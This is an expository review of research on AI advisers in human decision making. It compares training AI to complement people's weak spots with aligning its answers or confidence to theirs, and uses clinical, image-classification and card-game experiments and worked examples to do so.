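# AI advisers that complement people or agree with them, and whether routing between models can give both

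## How people decide with AI advice, and how the result is scored

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person, the decision maker, makes the final choice. Doctors use AI this way when they diagnose patients, as do forensic experts when they assess a face or a voice. The final choice is left to a person largely because someone has to be accountable for it. Researchers hope that the person and the AI will make fewer mistakes together than either would alone, but they disagree about what kind of AI would achieve this. Some want an adviser that is right where people tend to be wrong, while others want one that agrees with its user often enough for the user to listen to it.

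### One diagnosis from start to finish

A clinician on DermaChallenge, a teaching website hosted by the Medical University of Vienna, sees a magnified image of a pigmented spot on a patient's skin. She has to choose one of seven diagnoses, including melanoma and ordinary mole. Suppose she chooses mole. The screen then shows a bar for the probability that an AI model named PanDerm gives each diagnosis, and the melanoma bar is the longest. She can now keep her answer or change it.

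*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports an experiment in which 41 clinicians followed these steps. They were right 69% of the time on their own and 80% of the time when they saw the probabilities from PanDerm, the paper's model. The least experienced clinicians improved the most. PanDerm alone was right 81% of the time. In another experiment in the paper, 37 readers diagnosed photographs of 128 skin conditions and rated their confidence, both before and after seeing the AI's three most likely diagnoses. The generalists changed 28.6% of their diagnoses, and the dermatology group changed 12.9%.

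Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, reduce decision-making with AI advice to three quantities: the person's own judgement, the AI's recommendation, and the final decision the person makes from the two. They distinguish this setup, in which the person always makes the final decision, from "learning to defer", a related line of research in which the AI may decide some cases itself.

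Experimenters differ on whether people must commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people take AI advice, and 20 of them required an answer first. Four showed the advice together with the case, some of them as one part of a larger set of experiments. Without a first answer, researchers can't tell whether the advice changed the person's answer.

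### Scoring the team

Team accuracy is the share of final decisions, made by the person with AI advice, that are correct. In the skin-cancer experiment it was 80%. Whether that is a good result depends on the comparison, and the strictest comparison in common use is complementary team performance: the team must do better than the person alone and also better than the AI alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of loss, a measure of error on a set of cases:

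L(team) < min { L(person), L(AI) }

If loss is the share of wrong answers, the clinicians' loss was 0.31, PanDerm's was 0.19 and the team's was 0.20. The team therefore did slightly worse than PanDerm alone, though the difference was far from statistically significant, and the clinicians still improved by 11 percentage points. A hospital that would never let PanDerm diagnose unsupervised might reasonably care about that improvement and ignore the comparison with PanDerm alone.

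Ferrario and colleagues have their own criticisms of the formula. It gives only a yes or a no, without measuring the size of the gain or the time and effort the person spent to get it. It can't be computed until the true answers are known, so it can't help at the moment of decision. And a person and an AI that both perform poorly can pass by doing slightly better together than either does alone. These criticisms are fair, and they are a reason to read the three accuracies alongside the yes-or-no result. Passing is also uncommon. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) write in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* that researchers have rarely observed complementary team performance.

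A team's gains and losses show up in the cases where the person and the AI disagree. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort every case into one of eight patterns, according to whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were right. They prove that if people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, the team beats the AI alone exactly when justified refusals of advice outnumber mistaken ones, and beats the person alone exactly when justified switches to the AI's answer outnumber mistaken ones.

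Their clinical data show both outcomes. Twelve radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI. The radiologists scored 0.76 alone, the AI scored 0.80, and the team scored 0.77. The radiologists correctly refused wrong advice 202 times, but they also refused right advice 238 times, which kept the team's score below the AI's. In a second dataset, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI tool. This tool was less accurate than the simulated AI, but the team was more successful. The endoscopists scored 0.77 alone, the tool scored 0.73, and the team scored 0.80. The endoscopists were right to refuse the tool's advice 954 times and wrong to refuse it 251 times. They were right to switch to its answer 827 times and wrong to switch 540 times.

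### Reliance, trust and self-confidence

Reliance is how often the decision maker adopts the AI's recommendation. Trust is an attitude that may lead them to do so. Raees and Papangelis point out that the two don't always match. A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or think highly of a system mainly because it tends to agree with them. Amin and colleagues use both words for the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, so their statements about trust are about behaviour.

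A final answer that matches the advice doesn't show that the person adopted it. If the clinician's first answer is melanoma and PanDerm's longest bar is also for melanoma, she may give melanoma as her final answer without having considered the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice coincide. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer given that it differs from their own.

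The choice of measure can reverse a finding about how much people rely on AI advice. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, the radiologists' final answers matched the AI's in 71% of all readings, which suggests heavy reliance. But in the 507 readings where radiologist and AI had disagreed, the radiologists switched to the AI's answer 67 times, or 13%.

With seven diagnoses to choose from, the clinician can also drop her own answer and settle on one that neither she nor the AI had put first. Ferrario and colleagues use "reliance" only for picking one of the two original answers and treat anything beyond that as a richer kind of collaboration.

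Whether a person switches to the AI's answer depends in good part on self-confidence, meaning how sure they are of their own answer to a case before taking advice. In *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, Mahmood, Lu and Yin model this with a confidence threshold. People keep their own answer above the threshold (the confident region) and take the AI's otherwise (the unsure region). The rule is crude, but its direction has support. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who were more confident in their own planning ability submitted plans that followed the AI's advice less closely, though confidence in an ability is less specific than confidence about one case. Confident people can also be wrong, and Mahmood and colleagues stress that people often overestimate or underestimate themselves.

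### Two advisers with the same accuracy

In an invented example, a person who follows the threshold rule exactly decides ten yes-or-no cases. The person is confident on cases 1 to 6 and unsure on cases 7 to 10. Advisers A and B are each right on seven of the ten cases.

| Case | Self-confidence | Person alone | Adviser A | Adviser B | Final answer with A | Final answer with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
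| 1 | confident | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| 2 | confident | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | confident | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| 4 | confident | right | right | right | right | right |
| 5 | confident | right | right | right | right | right |
| 6 | confident | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 7 | unsure | right | right | right | right | right |
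| 8 | unsure | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 9 | unsure | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 10 | unsure | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| **Correct** | | **6** | **7** | **7** | **6** | **9** |

With adviser A, the team scores six, the same as the person alone and one fewer than A alone. With adviser B, it scores nine and achieves complementary team performance. A is wrong on cases 8, 9 and 10, where the person wants help and has no good answer. B makes its three mistakes on cases where the person is confident and ignores it. On case 6 both advisers are right, but neither helps because the person is sure of a wrong answer.

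A team's accuracy, then, depends on more than the accuracy of its adviser. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by formal analysis, showing that the correlation between the person's errors and the model's plays a large part in whether working together helps. It also finds that, on a range of real forecasting benchmarks, current models do not naturally meet the conditions for a gain. Mahmood and colleagues did find that people can do better with a less accurate AI. When 130 participants classified photographs of dogs and everyday objects, those with the more accurate AI (73%) reached a team accuracy of 68%, while those with the less accurate one (67%) reached 75%. The less accurate AI had been trained mainly on images that people tend to be unsure about.

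### Three things that go by the name of alignment

The word "alignment" causes trouble in this literature because it has at least three meanings.

Amin and colleagues call an AI aligned if developers train it to give the answer the decision maker would give. The researchers score it by how rarely it contradicts the person in the confident region. A perfectly aligned model can therefore be wrong when the person is wrong.

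"Human-aligned" can also describe an AI's confidence. The AI's confidence is human-aligned if, whenever both the clinician and the AI are more confident of melanoma in one group of patients than in another, melanoma is in fact more common in the first group. The AI's answers don't have to match the clinician's, so it could say 30% where the clinician would say 60%.

The third meaning is sharing human values, which is closest to what people usually mean by AI alignment. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies how people choose among AI advisers that match them in the recommended decision, the value-based reasoning behind it, or some mixture of the two. It focuses on personal and moral advice, where there may be no objectively correct answer and therefore no way to measure team accuracy. The debate about advisers that complement people or agree with them concerns the first two meanings,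 on questions whose answers can eventually be checked.

### The conflict, and four ways to deal with it

An adviser that concentrates on a person's weak spots will tend to be worse elsewhere, as B is on cases 1 to 3. The person is sure of those answers and sees the AI get them wrong. They may reasonably decide that the AI is unreliable and then ignore it on cases 8 to 10, where it could have helped. An adviser that agrees with the person avoids this loss of trust, but it also agrees with their mistake on case 6 and repeats their weak guesses on the cases where they are unsure.

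The ten cases can show roughly how much the first half of this lowers the team score. Amin and colleagues assume that a person who is unsure follows the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on cases where they are confident. Adviser B agrees with the person on two of the six confident cases, so the person would take its advice one time in three when unsure. The expected team score drops from nine to seven, no better than B alone. The size of the drop depends directly on this assumption, and how closely real people fit it is an empirical question.

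There are four positions on this problem. The first is that AI should complement people, which means training it to be accurate on the cases where they are unsure or often wrong, while accepting errors on the cases where they will ignore it anyway. Mahmood and colleagues built their less accurate but more useful model on this principle.

Others argue that the AI should agree with its user, or at least fit the user's judgement, because advice that people disregard cannot improve their decisions. This can mean training a model on a person's own answers or, as a much milder approach, adjusting the model's stated confidence to suit the person's.

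Amin and colleagues propose routing between two specialist models. They train one to agree with the person in the region where the person is confident, and the other to be right in the region where the person is unsure. For each case, a router picks which specialist's advice the person sees. On the ten cases, a perfect router would bring the score back to nine, with case 6 still wrong.

The last position is to keep a single model and adapt how it advises, for instance by not always giving an answer. Ferrario and colleagues mention systems that supply information to help the person refine a judgement but leave out the AI's own prediction, so a confident person has no verdict to reject.

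## The case for training AI on what people get wrong

Adviser B beat adviser A in the ten invented cases because it was right in cases where the person was ready to take its advice. Supporters of training AI this way generalise from the example, arguing that an adviser's accuracy matters only when its advice can change the decision. If a clinician will call a spot a mole whatever the screen shows, the AI's answer on that spot can't help or harm her patient, and any effort that went into getting it right was wasted. Yet standard training penalises a model equally for an error on that spot and one on a spot where she would have followed the advice.

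The argument applies only if the AI will make mistakes, since a model with no errors would be better than one with well-placed errors. But most models can't get every case right, because data are limited and some cases are hard, so it matters where they make their errors.

### Accepting the advice or solving the case oneself

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, put the argument in terms of costs. In their model the person sees the AI's answer and its confidence, and then either accepts the answer or solves the case alone. Accepting is free, while solving costs an amount of effort λ. A right final decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. The person solves cases correctly with probability a, which is the same for every case. A rational person who takes the AI's confidence at face value will accept whenever

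AI's confidence ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

In the paper's main setting, the person never errs (a = 1), a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns (β = 1), and checking subtracts half a point (λ = 0.5). The cut-off is then 0.75. Expected team utility is the average payoff. When the person solves the case, it is (1 + β)a − β − λ, which is half a point here, whatever the AI answered. When the person accepts the AI's answer, it is (1 + β)p − β, where p is the probability the AI gave to the correct answer. The AI can therefore improve utility only on accepted cases.

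A more accurate model can be worse for the team. Suppose one model is 90% sure on 50 of 100 cases and 70% sure on the rest, and its confidence is well founded, so it gets 80 right. The person accepts the first 50 answers, for 45 − 5 = 40 points, and solves the other 50, for 25 points. A second model is 90% sure on 70 cases and no better than a coin toss on 30, so it gets 78 right. The person now earns 63 − 7 = 56 points on the accepted cases and 15 on the others. The team earns 71 points with the less accurate model and 65 with the more accurate one, because the person has 20 fewer cases to solve.

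The experiments support the principle better than the training method. Bansal and colleagues retrained two classifiers, a linear model and a small neural network, to maximise expected team utility on six datasets. Two datasets were artificial, and four were real ones about lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Expected utility rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the model's accuracy fell in eleven. But expected utility depends on the model's probability estimates. When the researchers counted the payoffs that the simulated teams would have earned, the retrained model did worse in nine of the twelve comparisons, including all eight on real data.

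The credit-risk data show how this can happen. Retraining lowered the linear model's confidence so much that the person would solve every case alone. Expected utility rose from 0.487 to 0.5, but the actual payoff fell from 0.575 to 0.5. Bansal and colleagues suspected at first that their optimiser was getting stuck, so they cut the datasets down to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear model, but the mismatch remained. They describe it as a known problem in machine learning, where the quantity that training improves can differ from the one people care about.

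That work had no live participants, but a later experiment supports one of its premises, that an AI's confidence can help people decide which of its answers to accept. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) paired participants with AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Participants were more likely to beat both their own earlier score and the AI's score when the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well.

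### Training a model together with the person's answers

Bansal and colleagues assume a person who is equally good at every case, so there are no weak spots for the AI to cover. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) include weak spots by training on data that record both a person's answer and the true answer to each case. In their system, the machine looks at a case first and decides whether to ask the person, at a cost c. This is the reverse of how an adviser works, and closer to the deferral systems mentioned earlier.

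The usual way to build such a system is to train the best possible classifier and then add a rule for when to ask. Wilder and colleagues train the classifier and the rule at the same time. For each case the rule produces a number q between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the system should lean on the person. The training loss is

loss(true answer, q × person's answer + (1 − q) × model's answer) + c × q

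If q is 0.9 for some type of case, the model supplies only a tenth of the blended answer, and correcting its errors there barely lowers the loss. Training therefore improves the model mostly on cases where q is low, which it will have to handle without help.

The researchers tested this on recorded human answers in two fields. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort pictures of galaxies into five classes, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers is treated as the correct answer. In CAMELYON16, pathologists working under time pressure look for breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, and an expert with unlimited time provides the correct answer. Compared with training the parts separately, one version of the joint method cut the total loss on the galaxies by an average of 39% with a single-layer model and about 9% with a two-layer model. On the cancer slides, the average cuts were about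 5% with one layer and at most 2% with two. The gains grew when the researchers made a missed cancer count twice as much as a false alarm.

Joint training also changed which cancer slides the model got wrong. More than 68% of the pathologists' mistakes fell in a group that held 10% of the slides. The separately trained model had an error rate of 29% in that group, and the jointly trained model made no errors there. But the jointly trained model made more errors on a group of slides where the pathologists were almost perfect. This is the pattern the position predicts, though the first group contained only about 13 of the 127 slides.

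A single-layer model can represent only simple patterns, so some errors are unavoidable, and it matters a lot which cases it gets wrong. A larger model makes fewer errors, so training it for the team brings smaller gains. Wilder and colleagues conclude that training for the team matters most on hard tasks that machines cannot master alone.

### From a rule for taking advice to a training weight

Mahmood and colleagues give the final decision back to the person and ask how to train the adviser. They start from the threshold rule, where C is the person's self-confidence on a case.

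Suppose first that the developer knows the threshold. In every case above it, the team's mistakes are the person's own, and no change to the AI can prevent them. The developer should therefore give cases at or below the threshold a weight of 1 in training, and cases above it a weight of 0.

In practice developers don't know the threshold, and it varies between people and from one decision to the next. Mahmood and colleagues treat it as a random draw with distribution function F, so that F(C) is the probability that the threshold lies below C. On a case with self-confidence C, the person then keeps their own answer with probability F(C) and takes the AI's with probability 1 − F(C). The expected loss on that case is

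F(C) × person's loss + (1 − F(C)) × AI's loss

Training can't change the first term, so the developer minimises the team's total loss by minimising the AI's loss with each case weighted by 1 − F(C), the chance that the advice will count. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(C) = C and the weight is 1 − C.

The weights for three skin spots, seen by a clinician with different levels of self-confidence, come out as follows.

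| Spot | Self-confidence C | Weight if thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Weight if thresholds are spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly a mole | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Probably a mole | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Could be several things | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |

With the simple weight 1 − C, an error on the third spot counts twelve times as much in training as an error on the first. If the developer knows that all thresholds lie between 0.6 and 0.8, errors on the first spot don't count in training.

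The clinician's accuracy does not appear in the formula. A case where she is sure and wrong gets the same low weight as one where she is sure and right, because she will ignore the advice either way. The method therefore trains the AI on what people are unsure about, even though the aim is to cover what they get wrong. The derivation also assumes that the thresholds stay fixed whatever the AI does. Under this assumption, someone who watches the AI misjudge easy cases will still follow it on the hard ones. Amin and colleagues later dropped this assumption.

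### Simulated decisions and misplaced confidence

People are often sure of wrong answers and hesitant about right ones, so their confidence can be a poor guide to their errors. A developer who knows where people actually go wrong might do better to use that information directly instead.

Mahmood and colleagues tested this in a simulation of college admissions. They generated 100,000 applicants, each with a grade average and a test score. About three quarters belonged to a privileged group, for whom test scores predicted the right decision better than grades did. For the rest, grades were the better predictor. The simulated decision makers judged 90% of the privileged applicants correctly and 60% of the others. The researchers then distorted the decision makers' confidence by varying amounts. At the worst setting, the decision makers tended to be more confident about the applicants they judged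 badly. Nine times in ten, their confidence was centred on 0.8 for those applicants and on 0.7 for the ones they judged well.

Teams with the confidence-weighted AI beat teams with a standard AI at every level of distortion. They also beat teams whose AI was weighted by people's true error rates, most clearly when people's confidence was badly miscalibrated. The reason, as in the formula, is that people who are too sure of themselves won't listen to the AI even if it is excellent on the cases they get wrong, while people who doubt their own good answers will adopt the AI's bad ones.

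This answers the objection as far as the choice of weights goes. But as long as people follow the threshold rule, no adviser can correct the mistakes they make with confidence, like case 6 in the invented example. The simulated decision makers followed that rule exactly, so the result shows which weights suit the rule, but not that real people follow it.

Mahmood and colleagues also ran simulations with the same applicants in which the developer guesses the distribution of thresholds wrongly. The correct weights gave the largest gains for each of the five distributions they tried, but wrong weights usually helped too, except when people's thresholds clustered at the two extremes. The simple weight 1 − C did reasonably well in many of the settings, and they used it in most of their later tests.

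Reweighting helped most when the standard AI and the person were good at the same things. The standard AI was more accurate on privileged applicants because they were the majority. When the simulated people were better on underprivileged applicants, the standard AI already complemented them, and the reweighted model was much the same. Developers would therefore benefit from comparing the AI's errors with people's before retraining.

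### The WoofNette experiment

Mahmood and colleagues tested the method on real people in the experiment with dogs and everyday objects mentioned earlier. They needed a task with parts that people find easy and parts that they find hard, so they built a dataset called WoofNette from ten classes in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Five classes are everyday objects: churches, garbage trucks, gas pumps, golf balls and parachutes. The other five are dogs that are hard to tell apart unless one knows them: Australian terriers, border terriers, dingoes, Old English sheepdogs and Rhodesian ridgebacks. WoofNette has 9,446 training images and 4,054 test images, all shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels.

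The researchers then had to estimate self-confidence for thousands of images. In a pilot, 206 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, classified 500 of the training images without any AI, giving about nine answers per image. The researchers used the share of workers who agreed with the majority answer as a stand-in for confidence, and trained a second network to predict that share for the remaining images. The AI's training weights were therefore based on agreement among workers, without any measure of how certain each person felt. The stand-in tracked error to some extent. Pilot workers were right on 72% of the images with above-median predicted confidence and on 47% of the others.

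For the main experiment, the researchers trained two versions of the same network, one in the standard way and one with each image weighted by 1 − C. They randomly assigned each worker to one of the two AIs. Workers classified 18 images each with that AI's advice and earned a bonus for every correct answer if they got more than 70% right. After dropping those who failed attention checks, the researchers had 130 participants and 2,340 classifications.

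| Images | AI accuracy, standard | AI accuracy, confidence-weighted | Team accuracy, standard | Team accuracy, confidence-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| Objects | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Lower predicted confidence | 61% | 70% | 57% | 65% |
| Higher predicted confidence | 85% | 64% | 81% | 85% |
| All | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The seven-point gain in team accuracy was statistically significant, and roughly two thirds of it came from the dogs, as the theory predicts. On the dogs, the confidence-weighted AI was ten points more accurate, and the team's final answers improved by nearly as much.

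The results on objects are harder to explain. The confidence-weighted AI was 23 points worse on them than the standard AI, but the people it advised did slightly better. If people ignored advice whenever they were confident, the two groups should have scored the same. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that even the easy classes contain some hard images, on which the confidence-weighted AI gave better help. The difference may also be due to chance. They mark it as highly significant in their table but call it insignificant in their text, and a four-point gap across 1,144 classifications split between two groups is more consistent with the text. More importantly, bad advice on easy images did not visibly reduce people's accuracy, evidently because they could tell, for example, a church from a garbage truck.

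With the confidence-weighted AI, the team scored 75%, above the AI's 67% alone and the 66% that people had scored alone in the pilot. That would be complementary team performance, although the pilot used different images. With the standard AI, the team scored lower than the AI alone.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can prove. Each worker saw only eighteen images, so one who saw the AI get a few parachutes wrong had little time to lose patience with it. The researchers also stopped training both networks early, at a target accuracy of 65%, because fully trained networks would have been so accurate that people could add little. In further simulations, the confidence-weighted AI kept its lead across a range of target accuracies, but the size of the lead varied. The experiment therefore supports the method for AIs that are about as good as their users, but doesn't show how much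 the method would add to an AI that is much better than they are.

### Later experiments with live participants

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in a larger experiment. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six facts, with noise added to hold down its accuracy. The other used only the four that participants could understand. The two were almost equally accurate, but the first AI's estimates contained information that participants couldn't work out for themselves.

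The first AI helped people only slightly more than the second, reducing their average error by 6.24 percentage points compared with 5.96, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The difference was much larger, 6.94 against 5.31, for participants whose screens highlighted the features through which the AI added information that people lacked. If the groups were of similar size, these averages imply that the first AI reduced everyone else's error slightly less than the second, by about 5.9 points against 6.3. Advice based on information the user lacks may therefore be of little use unless the user can see where that information comes in. The researchers also built the first AI's advantage in by hand, so the experiment tested how people use complementary advice but didn't test a way to train an AI to give it.

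*ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a language model to find what an existing recommendation missed. The model reads a text, such as a radiologist's report, alongside a recommendation from a person or another model, and lists findings in the text that the recommendation missed. It is rewarded in proportion to how much its findings would improve the best possible decision, compared with using the recommendation alone, and gets no reward for findings that aren't in the text. The researchers report that, in a preregistered experiment on content moderation, people made better decisions when given the findings. This extends the principle of training on what people get wrong from answers to evidence, because the AI supplies the missing findings and the person still makes the decision.

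*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger AI and harder questions. More than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered the same questions on expert knowledge, factual claims, long documents and deception. On the 191 questions where the model was least confident, the researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. This help raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the model's suggestions were correct, but by only 5.3 points where the model was wrong, which was not statistically significant.

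People gained most where they were weak and the AI was right, as advocates of complementary training would expect. They did little to correct the AI. One reason is that the model was wrong on 31% of the full set of questions, and people were right on fewer than a third of those, or 8.9% of the total. Complementary training is meant to move an AI's errors onto cases that people can handle, and an ordinary model of this strength made few errors there. Xu and colleagues changed the kind of help people received but not the model, so they did not test whether retraining could move the rest of its errors.

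## The case for AI that fits its user's judgement

Complementary training treats people's willingness to take advice as fixed and adjusts where the AI makes errors to suit it. The rival view is that this willingness depends on the AI, so developers should first make sure people will use its advice. People often reject algorithmic recommendations, and the literature review in *Algorithm, expert, or both?* links this to worse decisions.

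To follow an AI selectively, a clinician also has to predict when it will be right. She does this using what Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, call her mental model of the AI, which contains her expectations of it and her strategy for relying on it. If the AI's accuracy varies in ways she can't anticipate, knowing that it is accurate on average isn't enough for her to decide whether to follow it in a particular case.

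Another argument is that the clinician has to answer for her decision, so she needs a defensible way to combine the AI's view with her own. If she strongly suspects melanoma, the AI gives it a probability of 10%, and she can't reconcile the two, she can only discard one of them.

These arguments can lead to two different designs. The first is to train a model to copy the clinician's answers. With a perfect copy, the team is as accurate as she is alone, so copying can help only indirectly, by making her more willing to accept other advice. The second is human-aligned confidence, which requires only that the AI's confidence make sense alongside hers.

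### When a calibrated AI misleads a rational person

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) defines this condition for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a spot is a melanoma. H is the person's confidence, before any advice, that the answer is yes, and B is the AI's. A clinician who is certain that a spot is harmless therefore has a low H, although her self-confidence is high. H takes only a few levels, such as low, medium and high.

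They assume a rational person follows a monotone rule. If the clinician would order a biopsy at one pair of confidence values for melanoma, hers and the AI's, she would also order one when both values are at least as high, all else equal. She would break this rule only if stronger signs of melanoma made her less willing to test for it.

Developers usually want an AI's confidence to be calibrated, which means that of the spots it gives a 40% chance of being melanoma, 40% are. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that calibration isn't enough. In infinitely many possible situations, every monotone rule does worse than the best possible rule, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and melanoma is more common at higher levels of the clinician's confidence.

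The table below illustrates one of their constructions with invented numbers. Each filled cell represents 100 patients and shows how many have melanoma.

| Clinician's suspicion | AI gives 40% | AI gives 50% | AI gives 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 20 | 80 | no patients |
| High | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The AI is calibrated, since 120 of the 300 patients in the first column have melanoma, as do 100 of the 200 in the second and 80 of the 100 in the third. The clinician's suspicion is also informative, because the melanoma rate rises from 20% to 50% to 60% as suspicion grows.

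Suppose a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy are equally bad. The best rule is to order a biopsy in the three cells with 80 melanomas, which gives the right decision for 480 of the 600 patients. But when the AI gives 50%, a clinician following this rule would order a biopsy if her suspicion is medium but not if it is high, which a rational clinician would not do. Under her best monotone rule, she also orders biopsies in the cell with high suspicion and an AI confidence of 50%, and makes the right decision for 420 patients.

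She still gains from the AI. She would get 360 patients right if she used only her own suspicion or only the AI's number. The team can therefore achieve complementary team performance even in this example. The theorem concerns how far the team falls short of the best possible result.

The problem comes from the middle column, where the AI's 50% is an average over two very different groups. The clinician can tell the groups apart, perhaps because she knows the patients' histories, but the AI can't. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the same problem can arise even when the AI gives the exact probability of melanoma based on everything it can observe. Making the AI better at using its own data may therefore not solve it.

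The AI's confidence is human-aligned if, whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

P(yes | H = h, B = b) ≤ P(yes | H = h′, B = b′)

The table violates this twice. Melanoma falls from 80 to 20 in the middle column as the clinician's suspicion rises from medium to high, and it falls by the same amount in the bottom row as the AI's confidence rises from 40% to 50%.

Real data will rarely satisfy the condition exactly, so the researchers also define an approximate version. It allows violations of up to α, after setting aside at most a fraction α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence. They prove that some monotone rule then comes within

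α × [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 1.5 × (u(0,0) − u(1,0))]

of the best expected utility, where u(t, y) is the value of making decision t when the outcome is y. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the bracket equals 2.5. An α of 0.02 then limits the loss to five percentage points, and perfect alignment removes the loss altogether. For large violations the formula guarantees nothing. The 60-point violations in the table would allow a loss of 150 points, while the actual loss is 10.

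### Calibrating within each level of confidence

Developers can achieve human-aligned confidence through multicalibration, a technique from algorithmic fairness research that calibrates a model within each of several groups as well as overall. Here, the cases are grouped by the person's level of confidence. For example, among patients whom the clinician finds highly suspicious and the AI gives a 40% chance of melanoma, 40% must have it. The same must be true at her other levels of suspicion.

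Multicalibration is enough to meet the condition because it makes the rate of melanoma in every cell equal the AI's number, so P(yes | H = h, B = b) = b whatever the value of h. If b ≤ b′, the rate in a cell with B = b can't exceed the rate in a cell with B = b′, as the condition requires. If the calibration is approximate, with each rate off by up to α/2, any violation is at most α.

In the example, the multicalibrated AI would replace its numbers in the bottom row with 80%, 20% and 80%. The clinician could then order a biopsy whenever the AI gave more than 50%. This is a monotone rule, and it gets all 480 patients right.

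To do this, the AI must take her suspicion as an input before it gives its own number, and it may give two clinicians different numbers for the same image. The developer also needs past cases that record the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the true outcome. One method groups these cases by the person's level of confidence, splits each group into equal-sized bins by the AI's confidence, and replaces the AI's number with the observed rate in the bin. More levels and finer bins require more data. Multicalibration is also stricter than alignment, which requires only that the rates come in the right order. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect that methods designed only for alignment could need less data.

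The researchers first checked the theory against recorded decisions from 471 people, who had judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and people's incomes with AI advice. The higher the AI's confidence, the further people's own confidence in a yes moved upwards, whatever they had thought at first. This fits the assumption of monotone rules. In all four tasks, people with advice separated yes cases from no cases better than people without it. They did better than the AI alone only in the city task, where the researchers found a single violation of alignment. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of alignment, and the researchers urge caution about the conclusion.

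### An experiment with playing cards

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then deliberately varied alignment in an online experiment with 703 participants, reported in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card picked at random from the pile, and stated how confident they were that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could revise both answers. They gained a point for a correct final guess and lost one for a wrong guess, and were paid £0.12 for each point they had at the end.

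Three groups had the same calibrated AI, and the researchers varied alignment by changing which cards people saw. Suppose the AI gives 50% for two piles, one 60% red and the other 40% red. The first group saw a fair sample of each pile. The second group's samples favoured red cards from the redder pile and black cards from the other, which pulled them away from the AI's confidence. The third group's samples were skewed the opposite way, towards the AI's confidence and often past it. People in the third group tended to be surer of red when the pile held less of it, the same pattern as in the middle column of the melanoma table.

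A fourth group saw samples like the third group's, but with the AI's confidence adjusted by multicalibration. The researchers used data from 302 of the 703 participants for the adjustment and divided the other 401 among the four groups.

| Cards shown | AI's confidence | Largest violation of alignment | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | calibrated | 0.06 | 0.0003 |
| Pulled away from AI's confidence | calibrated | 0.10 | 0.0007 |
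| Pulled towards AI's confidence | calibrated | 0.20 | 0.0069 |
| Pulled towards AI's confidence | multicalibrated | 0.12 | 0.0024 |

The researchers counted a guess as best if it named the colour that made up most of the pile. When people's first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. When the first guess was already the best one, they ended with it one or two points less often. Post-processing raised the share of best final guesses by about two points in both cases, but the evidence was strong only for rounds where the first guess was already the best one.

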